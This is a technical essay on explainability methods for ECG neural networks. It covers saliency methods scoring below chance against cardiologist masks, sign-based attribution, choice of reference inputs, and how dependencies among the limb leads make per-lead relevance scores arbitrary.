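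The same trick works on the toy ECG. If we add 1 millivolt to every sample and the model subtracts it again, the score becomes $(R - 1) + 6(ST - 1)$, and every patient gets the same score as before. But gradient times input now gives the R peak 2.2 and the ST segment 6.6, reversing their order.

### Thirteen methods on the same heartbeats

Researchers had often noticed that ECG saliency maps favour tall waves, but mostly in single examples. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency across a dataset. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 twelve-lead recordings, and trained one network for each of four conditions: atrioventricular block, myocardial ischaemia, right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block. All four were accurate, with areas under the curve between 0.93 and 0.99 on recordings not used in training.

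The team then applied 13 gradient-based saliency methods to the ECGs in which a network had correctly detected its target condition. They cut two heartbeats from each ECG, stretched or compressed each beat to 500 time steps, and pooled the relevance over all beats.

Gumpfer and colleagues first compared the size of the relevance with the size of the voltage, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if both order the samples identically. Averaged over the four conditions, the correlation was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for LRP-ε (a version of LRP with a stabilising term), 0.57 for gradient times input and 0.07 for the plain gradient. They acknowledge that part of this correlation follows from the formulas. Anything multiplied by the voltage tends to rise and fall with it, so even gradients unrelated to the waveform would give a positive correlation. The figures confirm that the derivation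 matters in practice, but they do not show that the maps are wrong.

The second test says more. Two cardiologists specified a reference mask for each condition, meaning the part of the heartbeat that diagnostic guidelines mark as decisive. For atrioventricular block this was the PR interval, for ischaemia the ST segment, and for both bundle branch blocks the QRS complex. Coverage is the share of a method's positive relevance that falls inside the mask. Because a wide mask catches more relevance by luck, the team compared each result with the coverage of a random map:

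$$\text{normalised coverage} = \frac{\text{coverage} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A normalised coverage of 100 per cent means all the relevance lies inside the mask, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the method puts less relevance there than a random map would. For ischaemia, a random map placed 38.1 per cent of its relevance in the ST segment. LRP-ε placed 4.6 per cent there, for a normalised coverage of (0.046 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381), or about −54 per cent. SIGN, a variant of LRP-ε that uses only the sign of the voltage, placed 63.8 per cent there, for a normalised coverage of 41.5 per cent.

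| Map | Mean correlation with voltage | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| Gradient times SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
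| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| The voltage itself | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |

*(The last four columns give normalised coverage. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing the recording with several reference inputs.)*

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. The exceptions were gradient times input and the three SIGN variants. Ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of the 13 methods.

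Methods that follow voltage score well on bundle branch block because the part of the beat that identifies the condition is also the tallest. A researcher who tested only on right bundle branch block would have ranked LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients at the top. Even there, the scores overstate the quality of the maps. These methods concentrate relevance on the R peak, whereas cardiologists recognise the condition by the width and shape of the whole QRS complex. The mask covers the entire complex, so a map that marks one point inside it scores as well as a map that traces the shape.

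Voltage alone can't explain the failure on ischaemia, though. When Gumpfer and colleagues used voltage as the map, 35.1 per cent of it fell in the ST segment, close to chance and far more than the 4.6 per cent for LRP-ε. Gradient times input put more of its map there than chance would, even though it correlated strongly with voltage on the ischaemia recordings (0.65), while the plain gradient put less there than chance would, despite hardly correlating with voltage (−0.09).

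Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient times input did better because it does not subtract a reference input. This may be right for DeepSHAP, which compares the recording with other recordings. It is less convincing for Integrated Gradients with a flat reference, because subtracting zero changes nothing. According to SignXAI's *Explanation Methods List*, a flat reference is the default in the group's own software. With a flat reference, both methods multiply by the same voltage and can differ only in the gradients. Gradient times input uses the gradient at the recording, while Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the path from the flat line to the recording.

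The ranking is reasonably robust within the study and held when the team moved the mask edges by up to 10 of the 500 time steps. Widening the masks by 20 steps lifted several voltage-driven methods above chance, but only because the wider ischaemia mask included part of the QRS complex. The masks also do not distinguish between leads, so relevance in the right part of the beat counts even in a lead with no useful information. All four networks used the same design and dataset, and none of the conditions was a rhythm disorder.

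A more serious limit is that the masks measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also argue that the methods cannot all be equally faithful, because the same network cannot account for both 4.6 and 63.8 per cent of the relevance being in the ST segment. The toy model is a counterexample. The gradient gives the ST segment 86 per cent of the relevance and gradient times input gives it 33 per cent, yet both describe the model exactly. A large gap between two methods may therefore mean only that they measure different things.

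The study implies that if an auditor runs LRP-ε on an ischaemia network and finds almost no relevance in the ST segment, that is poor evidence that the network ignores the segment.

### Replacing the voltage with its sign

SIGN keeps the direction of the voltage and throws away its size:

$$\phi_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In LRP, the SIGN rule changes only the last step, which passes relevance from the network's first layer back to the recording. Ordinarily, each sample's share depends on its voltage times a learned weight. The SIGN rule replaces the voltage with its sign, which is +1 for a voltage above zero and −1 for a voltage below it.

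The idea came from image recognition, where the original problem was that methods that multiply by the input give little relevance to dark pixels, whose values lie near zero. *Attribution Mask* (2021) multiplied gradients by the sign of the input on two collections of small photographs. Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023) developed the approach further in *SIGNed explanations*, also with networks that classify photographs.

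On the toy patient, SIGN gives 1 for the R peak and 6 for the ST segment, the same scores as the plain gradient. SIGN multiplies the gradient by +1 or −1, which can't change the size of a score, so the two methods can differ only in which samples count for the diagnosis and which count against it.

The difference matters when ischaemia lowers the ST segment instead of raising it. A model that detects this might use the score $R - 6 \times ST$. For a patient whose ST segment is at −0.1 millivolts, the gradient there is −6, because raising the voltage would lower the ischaemia score. SIGN turns this into +6, which marks the depressed segment as evidence for ischaemia. A test that counts only positive relevance, such as the one by Gumpfer and colleagues, would ignore the plain gradient's value at this segment.

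This probably explains why adding the sign raised the gradient's ST coverage from 32.8 to 52.2 per cent. The improvement is useful to readers who want evidence for and against a diagnosis shown in different colours. But many ECG maps show absolute values, which makes the gradient look the same with or without the sign wherever the voltage is not exactly zero. Plain LRP-ε and its SIGN version still look different on these maps, because only the plain version shrinks the scores of low-voltage samples.

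SIGN also has drawbacks. Its scores have no meaningful total. In the first toy example they sum to 7, while the model's score is 1.8. On the isoelectric line, where the voltage wavers around zero, a few microvolts of noise determine whether a sample counts for or against the diagnosis. This is a problem for atrioventricular block, because much of the interval used to diagnose it is isoelectric. SignXAI lets users set a threshold other than zero, but they would then have to justify the value.

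Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they invented the method they tested, and they have published their code. A team from Freiburg and Karlsruhe has also used the method. In *Unlocking the black box* (2026), they applied SmoothGrad with SIGN, Grad-CAM and plain gradients to a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. All three methods highlighted clinically relevant regions, but the regions differed between methods on the same ECG. The team did not conclude which method was right and plans a systematic evaluation with clinical specialists.

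### Choosing a reference input

Another remedy is to keep the multiplication and choose a better reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests saliency methods on models of weather-like systems, considers having to name a reference an advantage, because it makes explicit which question the map answers. With a flat line as the reference, the question is how the recording differs from one with no heartbeat, which few doctors would ask about a patient they are examining.

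Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) argue in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that no state of a living heart produces an ECG of zeros, and that cardiologists look for departures from a normal or resting trace. They therefore used a resting ECG, rather than zeros, as the reference for Integrated Gradients. Their network recognised seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5 per cent accuracy in recordings from 54 people who wore a portable ECG device.

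A real heartbeat used as a reference has to be aligned in time with the recording it is compared to, whereas a flat line does not. If the two recordings start at different points of the cardiac cycle, the formula subtracts a T wave from a QRS complex, and the map fills with differences unrelated to exercise. Getnet and colleagues align the two by sliding the resting trace along the exercise trace. At each position they multiply the traces sample by sample and add up the products, and they keep the position with the largest total.

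In the resulting maps, QRS complexes scored low in nearly all activities and the regions around the P and T waves scored high, the reverse of the usual pattern. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible, since movement changes the small waves a great deal and the QRS complex very little. The network may well have learned this, but the formula favours this outcome, just as a flat reference favours the opposite one. Where the exercise trace matches the resting trace, $x_i - x'_i$ is near zero, so the relevance is also near zero, however the network uses the sample.

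Sliding can still leave large differences between the traces if the alignment is slightly off or the heart rates differ. The upstroke of a QRS complex may climb 1 millivolt in 20 milliseconds, so a 4-millisecond alignment error creates a difference of 0.2 millivolts, twice the ST elevation in the toy example. If beats are 1,000 milliseconds apart at rest and 600 during exercise, aligning the first QRS complexes puts the second one in the exercise trace over a flat stretch of the resting trace, and its full height enters the formula again. The low QRS scores suggest that this mismatch did not dominate the results, but it could in other recordings.

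The reference input can instead be an average recording, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that an average can be a state that the system never takes. Averaging ECGs that start at different points of the cardiac cycle gives something close to a flat line, because peaks in some recordings coincide with gaps in others.

Random noise can also serve as the reference input. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression and brain recordings, tried both zeros and noise with the mean and variance of its training data. The noise keeps the signal's typical size but destroys its order in time. On an ECG, using this reference would compare a heartbeat with a disordered signal of similar strength.

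Integrated Gradients also depends on the intermediate signals between the reference and the recording. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that a path from zero only scales the whole series up. Halfway along, all the waves in an ECG are at half their height and in their original places. A PR interval of 220 milliseconds stays the same length at every step, so the path never includes a beat with a normal interval. The network may never have seen such shrunken signals in training, or it may have learned to treat them as abnormal, since low QRS voltage can be a sign of fluid around the heart.

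TIMING, a modified form of Integrated Gradients, keeps randomly chosen segments of the recording at full size while it scales the rest, and averages the gradients over many such choices. This means the gradients are also computed on signals in which some relations between segments no longer hold. On a task that predicts death in hospital, its authors removed the highest-scoring points one after another and added up the changes in the prediction. The total was 0.366 ± 0.021 for TIMING and 0.342 ± 0.021 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, so the gain is small. TIMING would still have the main weakness for ECGs, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the voltage and so gives a sample on the isoelectric line a score of zero.

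### Removing part of a heartbeat

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP don't use gradients, but they must replace each segment they remove with other values, because the network needs a voltage at every time step. No value naturally means "missing" in an ECG, since even a flat trace is a measurement. *GRAIL* makes the stronger claim that the choice of replacement "is the explanation".

Zero is the obvious filler for occlusion. In the toy model, flattening the R peak lowers the score by 1.2 and flattening the ST segment lowers it by 0.6, which matches gradient times input. Occlusion with a flat line therefore also favours tall waves, even though it uses no gradient. Flattening the P waves may raise the score of a network that detects atrial fibrillation.

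Flattening a QRS complex creates a trace that no heart could produce, because the remaining T wave records the ventricles recovering from an activation that the trace no longer shows. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing complex or the impossible beat, and the size of the change doesn't show which.

Noise avoids the unnaturally flat stretch, but its strength is hard to set. QRS complexes take up little of the recording but account for most of its variation. A triangular complex 1 millivolt high and 80 milliseconds wide, repeated once a second, alone gives the trace a root-mean-square voltage of about 0.16 millivolts. Noise matched to that voltage is larger than a typical P wave. Between two beats it could resemble the fine, irregular waves of atrial fibrillation, which makes it a poor way to represent an absence of evidence.

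Interpolation draws a straight line from the last sample before the gap to the first sample after it. This avoids sudden jumps and removes a P wave cleanly, because the trace is near zero on both sides. But if a raised ST segment measures 0.1 millivolts at both edges of the gap, the line also runs at 0.1 millivolts and restores the elevation. Occlusion then gives the segment a score of zero, although it contributed 0.6 and was the only difference between this patient and the normal beat. Widening the gap until it reaches the isoelectric line on both sides would remove the elevation, but also the QRS complex and the T wave.

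The size of the removed piece also matters. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) compared four approaches on a network that classifies heart rhythms. Permutation importance and KernelSHAP, which estimate a sample's relevance by changing or removing inputs, gave cluttered maps, while gradient-based methods and DeepLIFT marked recognisable waves. The clutter may arise because replacing a single sample leaves a spike or notch in an otherwise smooth trace, and the network reacts to it. The comparison was based on how well the maps matched clinical reasoning, so the cleaner maps are not necessarily more faithful to the network.

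Gumpfer and colleagues left all such methods out of their comparison because removing part of an ECG produces signals unlike any the network has seen. Their finding that nine of 13 methods scored below chance therefore applies only to gradient-based methods. It is unknown how occlusion or KernelSHAP would have scored against the same masks.

The choice of filler can change which method scores best. *GRAIL* fills each gap with a plausible wave from a generative model. On ECG beats, its faithfulness score was 0.828 when the test used these waves, compared with 0.625 for an older method. When the test used a cruder replacement, the older method scored 0.506 and *GRAIL* scored 0.374.

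## Why a score for one lead cannot be read on its own

Researchers often add up the relevance in each lead of an ECG and rank the leads by their totals. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* (Singstad and Muten, 2025) did this with LIME for a network that recognises 30 heart conditions, and the limb leads ranked above the chest leads. The six limb leads come from only three electrodes, and any two of them determine the other four, but this kind of ranking treats all twelve leads as separate sources of evidence. A network can get the same information from different limb leads, so their ranking depends partly on which ones it happened to use.

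### Twelve leads, eight measurements

Let RA, LA and LL be the voltages at the right arm, the left arm and the left leg. (The electrode on the right leg only helps to suppress electrical noise.) The three standard limb leads are differences between pairs of electrodes:

$$\text{I} = LA - RA, \qquad \text{II} = LL - RA, \qquad \text{III} = LL - LA$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives II − I = LL − LA, which is lead III. The leads aVR, aVL and aVF, known as the augmented leads, each compare one electrode with the average of the other two. For example, aVF is LL − (RA + LA)/2. If we measure all voltages from the right arm, then RA = 0, LA = I and LL = II, so aVF = II − I/2. The other two follow in the same way:

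$$\text{III} = \text{II} - \text{I}, \quad \text{aVR} = -\frac{\text{I} + \text{II}}{2}, \quad \text{aVL} = \text{I} - \frac{\text{II}}{2}, \quad \text{aVF} = \text{II} - \frac{\text{I}}{2}$$

These identities hold at every instant, in health and disease, wherever the electrodes are placed. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, explain that modern machines measure two limb signals and calculate the other four limb leads from them. Each of the six chest leads adds its own measurement, so a 12-lead ECG contains eight independent signals. Cardiologists keep the four redundant leads because the extra viewing angles help people recognise patterns.

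Of the 30,000 samples in a ten-second recording with 250 readings per second, only 20,000 are independent. The other 10,000 follow by arithmetic.

### Equal scores, different leads

Suppose lead I measures 0.5 millivolts and lead II measures 0.9 at the same instant. Then III is 0.4, aVR is −0.7, aVL is 0.05 and aVF is 0.65. The table shows the relevance that gradient times input gives to each lead in four simple models that all return 0.65.

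| Model | I | II | III | aVR | aVL | aVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aVF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| II − I/2 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (II + III)/2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −(aVR + aVL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a flat reference input give the same numbers because the models are linear. Each map correctly describes its own model's formula. But the four models return the same score for every patient, so nobody could distinguish them by testing them on real ECGs. A doctor using the maps to check whether the network relied on aVF would reach a different conclusion from each one.

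The same thing can happen in any network, however complicated. The expression III − II + I is zero on every real ECG, so adding a multiple of it to a network's score $f$ changes no prediction:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + c\,(\text{III} - \text{II} + \text{I})$$

But the gradient rises by $c$ for leads I and III and falls by $c$ for lead II. In the example, gradient times input changes by $0.5c$ for lead I, $-0.9c$ for lead II and $0.4c$ for lead III. These changes always add up to zero. With $c = 10$ they are 5, −9 and 4, far larger in magnitude than the 0.65 the map is supposed to explain.

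Each of the four identities gives an expression of this kind, so at every time step there are four independent ways to move relevance between the limb leads without changing any prediction.

### What training leaves to chance

Training is unlikely to produce a network with $c = 10$, but it does not push $c$ towards zero either. In a network that receives the 12 leads as channels, each first-layer filter has 12 weights at each time offset, one per lead, which form a vector $w$. Let $x$ be the 12 voltages at one instant, and let $n$ be the vector with 1, −1 and 1 for leads I, II and III and 0 for the rest. Then $n \cdot x = 0$ for every real ECG.

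Gradient descent adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss $L$, a measure of the network's errors on the training data. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the voltages that the filter met:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_s \delta_s\, x_s$$

Here $x_s$ holds the lead values at instant $s$ of the training recordings, and $\delta_s$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the filter's output at that instant. Every $n \cdot x_s$ is zero, so $n \cdot \partial L / \partial w$ is zero too. An update with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\, \partial L / \partial w$, which does not change $n \cdot w$. The quantity $w_\text{I} - w_\text{II} + w_\text{III}$ therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. The other three identities fix three more combinations of weights in the same way, so training can change the weights in only eight of 12 independent directions.

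These leftovers affect a gradient map even though they never affect a prediction, because the gradient at the input is a sum of first-layer weights multiplied by the gradients passed back from later layers. The random parts partly cancel across many filters, so they probably add noise to the limb-lead scores rather than dominate them. They matter more in networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

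Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Fitting the data does not counteract this shrinkage in the redundant part, so that part is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. This can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, 90 per cent of the redundant part remains after 10,000 steps and 37 per cent after 100,000.

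If training continues long enough, weight decay leaves the smallest weights that still give the same output. For a model whose score equals aVF, these weights are 2/7 for leads II, III and aVF, −1/7 for aVR and aVL, and 0 for lead I. In the example, gradient times input then gives 0.26 to lead II, 0.19 to aVF, 0.11 to III, 0.10 to aVR and −0.01 to aVL. The map no longer depends on chance, but it ranks lead II above aVF only because weight decay favors small weights, not because of anything about the heart.

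Many networks learn with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, every weight moves by about the same amount $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradients for leads I, II and III are all positive, all three weights fall by $\eta$, and so does $w_\text{I} - w_\text{II} + w_\text{III}$. Adam therefore changes the redundant part, but this change comes from how it scales the steps, not from any evidence in the ECGs. The final value of the redundant part is its random starting value plus this drift.

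Preprocessing can weaken the argument. Dividing each lead by a fixed number only changes the coefficients in the identities, but if the software rescales each lead separately in every recording, the coefficients differ from patient to patient, and no single direction is redundant for all patients. Adding independent noise to each lead during training also breaks the identities and acts much like weight decay.

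### Removing one lead at a time

Occluding a whole lead measures the effect on the prediction directly, but it creates an ECG that no patient could produce. If we set aVF to zero and leave the other leads alone, leads I and II still measure 0.5 and 0.9 millivolts, which means aVF should be 0.65. No such recording appeared in training, so training did not determine how the network responds to one. Among the four models in the table, setting aVF to zero removes the entire score of the model that uses aVF and doesn't change the scores of the other three.

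Flattening aVF in a physically possible way requires changing the voltage at an electrode. The left arm is at 0.5 millivolts and the left leg at 0.9, both measured from the right arm. Lowering the left leg to 0.25, the average of the two arms, brings aVF to zero. But it also changes II to 0.25, III to −0.25, aVR to −0.375 and aVL to 0.375. The chest leads change too, because the machine measures each of them against the average of the three limb electrodes, called Wilson's central terminal. That average falls from 0.47 to 0.25, so every chest lead rises by 0.22 millivolts. Lead I is the only one of the other eleven leads that keeps its value.

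*MSAIC-Net* (2026) disrupts one lead at a time, leaves the others unchanged, and takes the resulting fall in accuracy as that lead's importance. The paper describes the disruption in one place as replacing the lead with random noise of similar strength and in another as shuffling it between recordings. The network for detecting scars in the heart muscle received eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6), and lead I was among the three that mattered most. The network for detecting heart attacks received all twelve leads, and there lead I had only a moderate effect, while III and aVL had the smallest.

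Redundancy would produce this pattern, because a network with twelve leads can recover the information in lead I from II and III. The comparison does not prove that redundancy was the cause, since the two networks had different tasks and different patients. Still, the low scores for III and aVL are only weak evidence that those views are unimportant for recognising a heart attack. V2 ranked first in both tasks, and the equations relating the limb leads do not affect that result.

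Singstad and Muten's ranking has a similar weakness, because LIME has to divide importance among limb leads that carry the same information. The limb leads may well belong near the top as a group, since the study's 30 conditions include left and right axis deviation, which doctors read from those leads. Their order within the group is much harder to interpret.

### Chest leads overlap without being redundant

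Each chest lead has its own electrode, and Kligfield and colleagues stress that no calculation recovers one exactly from the rest of the ECG. The information in the chest leads does overlap, however. Gradowski and Buchner (2025), in *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content*, measured how much by training 25 networks to reconstruct missing chest leads from different sets of available leads, then testing them on 7,061 stretches of ECG from a separate collection. V1 and V6 were the easiest to reconstruct from a single limb lead, and V3 was the hardest. Adding a chest lead to the input helped most with reconstructing its immediate neighbours. For example, adding V2 greatly improved the reconstruction of V1 and V3.

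Relevance can therefore still move between neighbouring chest leads, but the prediction changes somewhat. Suppose V1, V2 and V3 measure 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 millivolts. The average of V1 and V3 is 0.55, close to V2. Adding 2 × (V2 − (V1 + V3)/2) to a model's score lowers it by only 0.1, but raises the relevance of V2 by 1.0 and lowers that of V1 by 0.2 and that of V3 by 0.9. Two networks with nearly equal predictions could therefore have quite different relevance rankings for these leads.

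However, the small difference between V2 and its neighbours is real information, and the diagnosis may depend on it. A network can learn from this difference, but slowly, because it is small in most recordings. The data therefore determine per-lead scores poorly for the chest leads, and for the limb leads they do not determine part of each score at all.

Occluding V2 is also less artificial than occluding aVF. A loose electrode can flatten V2 in a real recording and leave the other leads intact, but no electrode fault can flatten aVF alone.

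Even a reliable score for V2 would not show which part of the heart the network relied on, because every active part of the heart contributes to the voltage in a lead. Kligfield and colleagues describe the belief that a lead records only the region beneath its electrode as a common mistake. *MSAIC-Net* presents the high rank of V2 as an association with certain ECG features in its patients rather than as the location of a scar.

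### How a network mixes the leads

The design of the network adds another difficulty, as shown by Ragonesi and colleagues' experiment on locating the extra pathway in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. Each simulated ECG covered 200 time steps around the QRS complex in 12 leads, or 2,400 samples. The team set aside 10 per cent of the recordings for testing.

They built three versions of the same three-layer convolutional network, which differed in how the ECG entered.

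| Input format | Filters | Accuracy | Grad-CAM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads joined end to end in one long series | One-dimensional, moving along the series | 91.98% | Fewer than one per sample |
| Leads as 12 parallel channels | One-dimensional, moving along time | 95.48% | One per time step |
| Leads as the columns of an image | Two-dimensional, moving along time and across leads | 95.03% | One per sample |

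In the parallel format, each filter covers a stretch of time in all 12 leads and adds the results into a single number. Networks for brain recordings often combine their channels in the same way. A feature map then has 200 values, one per time step, so Grad-CAM can score time steps but not individual leads. Guided Backpropagation continues back to the input, so it scores all 2,400 samples.

Joining the leads end to end keeps them separate at first, but it also places the same instant in neighbouring leads 200 steps apart. The first-layer filters were only 100 steps long, so they could not compare two leads at the same moment. The filters also moved ten steps at a time, so the feature maps, and therefore the Grad-CAM map, were shorter than the recording.

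Ragonesi and colleagues therefore explained the image version. Its Grad-CAM map has one column per lead, but each column can also reflect other leads because the filters were nine columns wide. After one layer, a column can contain information from nine leads, and after three layers every column can draw on all twelve. Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that interactions with other leads may influence each lead's score.

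Most of the network's 44 errors on the test recordings involved pathways near the border between two of the 24 regions, and in 39 of them the correct region was its second choice. For 75 of the recordings, the regions were redrawn to match two sets of rules that doctors use to locate the pathway. The network got all 75 right, while the rules got 76 and 72 per cent right.

### The lead-importance index

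To rank the leads, Ragonesi and colleagues took the Guided Grad-CAM map $M$ of every correctly classified test recording. For each region $c$, they calculated the share of the total relevance that fell in lead $l$:

$$LI_l^c = \frac{\sum_{x \in C_c}\sum_t |M_{tl}(x)|}{\sum_{k=1}^{12}\sum_{x \in C_c}\sum_t |M_{tk}(x)|}$$

Here $C_c$ is the set of recordings that the network correctly assigned to the region, and $t$ runs over the time steps. The index uses absolute values, so evidence for and against a region counts equally. V2 ranked highest overall, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL, and lead I ranked last. V2 also ranked first when the pathways were grouped by ventricle, followed in both groups by the same three leads in varying order.

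They attribute the high rank of the augmented leads to a "unipolar configuration". They say aVL and aVF measure one electrode against Wilson's central terminal, while leads I, II and III measure the difference between two electrodes. The unipolar configuration supposedly makes the signal larger and subtle changes easier for the network to detect.

Madias (2008), in *On Recording the Unipolar ECG Limb Leads*, describes how each augmented lead compares one limb electrode with the average of the other two, instead of with Wilson's terminal. Emanuel Goldberger introduced this arrangement in 1942. It makes the augmented leads 50 per cent larger than the older leads VR, VL and VF, which used Wilson's terminal, but not larger than leads I, II and III. If the three electrodes formed an equilateral triangle in a uniform electric field, a standard lead would measure along a side, and an augmented lead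 would measure from a corner to the middle of the opposite side. That distance is 0.87 times the length of a side, so the largest voltage an augmented lead could show would be slightly smaller than a standard lead's. Kligfield and colleagues advise against the word "unipolar", because every lead compares two voltages. aVR has the same construction as aVL and aVF but is not among the top four leads.

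The identities create a more basic problem for the ranking. Lead I, supposedly the least informative, follows exactly from two of the supposedly most informative leads:

$$\text{I} = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\text{aVL} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{aVF}\right)$$

In the earlier example, this is 4/3 × (0.05 + 0.325) = 0.5. Lead II and the remaining limb leads can also be calculated from aVL and aVF. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest training smaller networks on the top-ranked leads alone. Such a network might work well, but that would not confirm the ranking, because leads I and II would supply exactly the same information as aVL and aVF. The low rank of lead I also does not count against one of the clinical rules they tested, which begins by checking the direction of the delta wave in leads I and V1.

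The order of the columns may also have influenced the ranking. Ragonesi and colleagues do not state the order, but suppose it was the usual one: I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, then V1 to V6. A filter nine columns wide, centred on each column in turn, would then cover aVL, aVF, V1 and V2 from nine positions and every other lead from fewer. Lead I, at the edge, would be covered from only five. Those four middle leads ranked highest, and lead I ranked lowest. This could be a coincidence, and V6, at the other edge, would have the same disadvantage as lead I. Retraining the network with the columns in a different order would test whether the order affects the ranking.

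Some evidence from outside the network supports the importance of V2. Ragonesi and colleagues cite *A computational study on the influence of antegrade accessory pathway location* (2024), in which Gillette, Winkler and colleagues also found V2 to be the lead most sensitive to the pathway's position. That result comes from the signals themselves, so column order cannot explain it. But it concerns the same simulated ECGs, and Ragonesi and colleagues accept that another chest lead might vary most with a different torso or a heart at a different angle.

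### Feeding the network eight leads

The simplest remedy is to leave out the four calculated leads. Arends and colleagues gave their networks only leads I, II and V1 to V6. No combination of these eight leads is always zero, so the data can influence every weight in the first layer.

The score of a limb lead still depends on which other limb lead accompanies it. The next table shows the relevance for the same aVF score of 0.65 when the network receives different pairs of limb leads.

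| Limb leads in the input | Formula for the score | I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | II − I/2 | −0.25 | 0.90 | – |
| I and III | III + I/2 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 |
| II and III | (II + III)/2 | – | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A score for lead I has no definite meaning until we specify which other lead is held fixed, because lead I can correctly count for or against the same diagnosis. If lead II is fixed, raising lead I means raising the voltage at the left arm. This lowers aVF, so lead I counts against the diagnosis. If lead III is fixed, raising lead I means lowering the voltage at the right arm, which raises aVF, so lead I counts in favour.

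Eight-lead input does not remove the other sources of disagreement either. The maps of Arends and colleagues still varied between saliency methods and between networks trained from different random starts.

### Scoring the limb leads as a group

Another remedy is to add the relevance of all six limb leads at each time step and report the sum. Every row in both tables of relevance for the aVF score then gives 0.65. The sum stays the same because adding an expression that is always zero only moves relevance between limb leads. The group score therefore does not depend on the random leftovers from training or on which limb leads the network received.

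Adding up the limb leads' scores works for gradient times input, and for Integrated Gradients if the reference input obeys the identities, as a flat line does. It fails for plain gradients and for absolute values. With absolute values, the four models in the first table get group scores of 0.65, 1.15, 0.65 and 0.75. Adding up the limb leads would therefore not fix the index of Ragonesi and colleagues. For occlusion, the equivalent is to flatten all six limb leads together, which satisfies the identities.

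If the limb leads share a single score, the map can no longer show differences between views that doctors treat separately. For example, a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart typically raises the ST segment in leads II, III and aVF, while one in the side wall may raise it in I and aVL.

### Projecting the scores into the heart

In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) combine the scores of all twelve leads and show the result on a picture of the heart. CineECG is an existing technique that uses the 12-lead ECG to reconstruct the average path of the electrical impulse through a three-dimensional model of the heart. The team trained a network to separate normal from abnormal 12-lead ECGs and calculated a saliency map. At each time step, they summed the signed relevance over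 the leads and coloured the corresponding point on the path.

Two experts marked the important parts of 20 recordings, once on the ECG and once on the CineECG path. The team measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the length of the overlap divided by the combined length of the two marked parts. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. With Integrated Gradients, the projected map scored 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.62), and the ordinary 12-lead map scored 0.47 (0.44 to 0.52).

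The identities leave the sum over leads unchanged, so the method avoids the arbitrary division between limb leads. The improvement in the Dice score is harder to interpret, because the experts marked particular leads as well as times on the ECG, whereas the projected map only has to match times. The team also chose the best saliency method, processing and threshold for each format on the same 20 recordings they used to compare the formats.

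A map can also get a high Dice score without being informative. KernelSHAP's maps had almost no rank correlation with the experts' markings, yet they scored 0.46 on the CineECG path and 0.42 on the ECG. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.10 higher on the path and 0.05 higher on the ECG. The projected map still gains more, but both gains are small. It also agreed better with the experts when the network's diagnosis differed from theirs (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this to suggest that the map can find the abnormality even when the network gives the wrong label. With so few recordings, the difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to treat a plausible map as a sign of a correct diagnosis.

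One of their cases shows why a mismatch between leads can mislead. The patient had left anterior fascicular block, a fault in one branch of the left ventricle's conduction system. The expert pointed to the shape of the QRS complex in aVL, but the 12-lead map was strongest in III and V3. In the limb leads, the network and the expert may have used the same feature. aVL equals (I − III)/2, so whatever happens in lead III also appears in aVL, upside down and at half the size.

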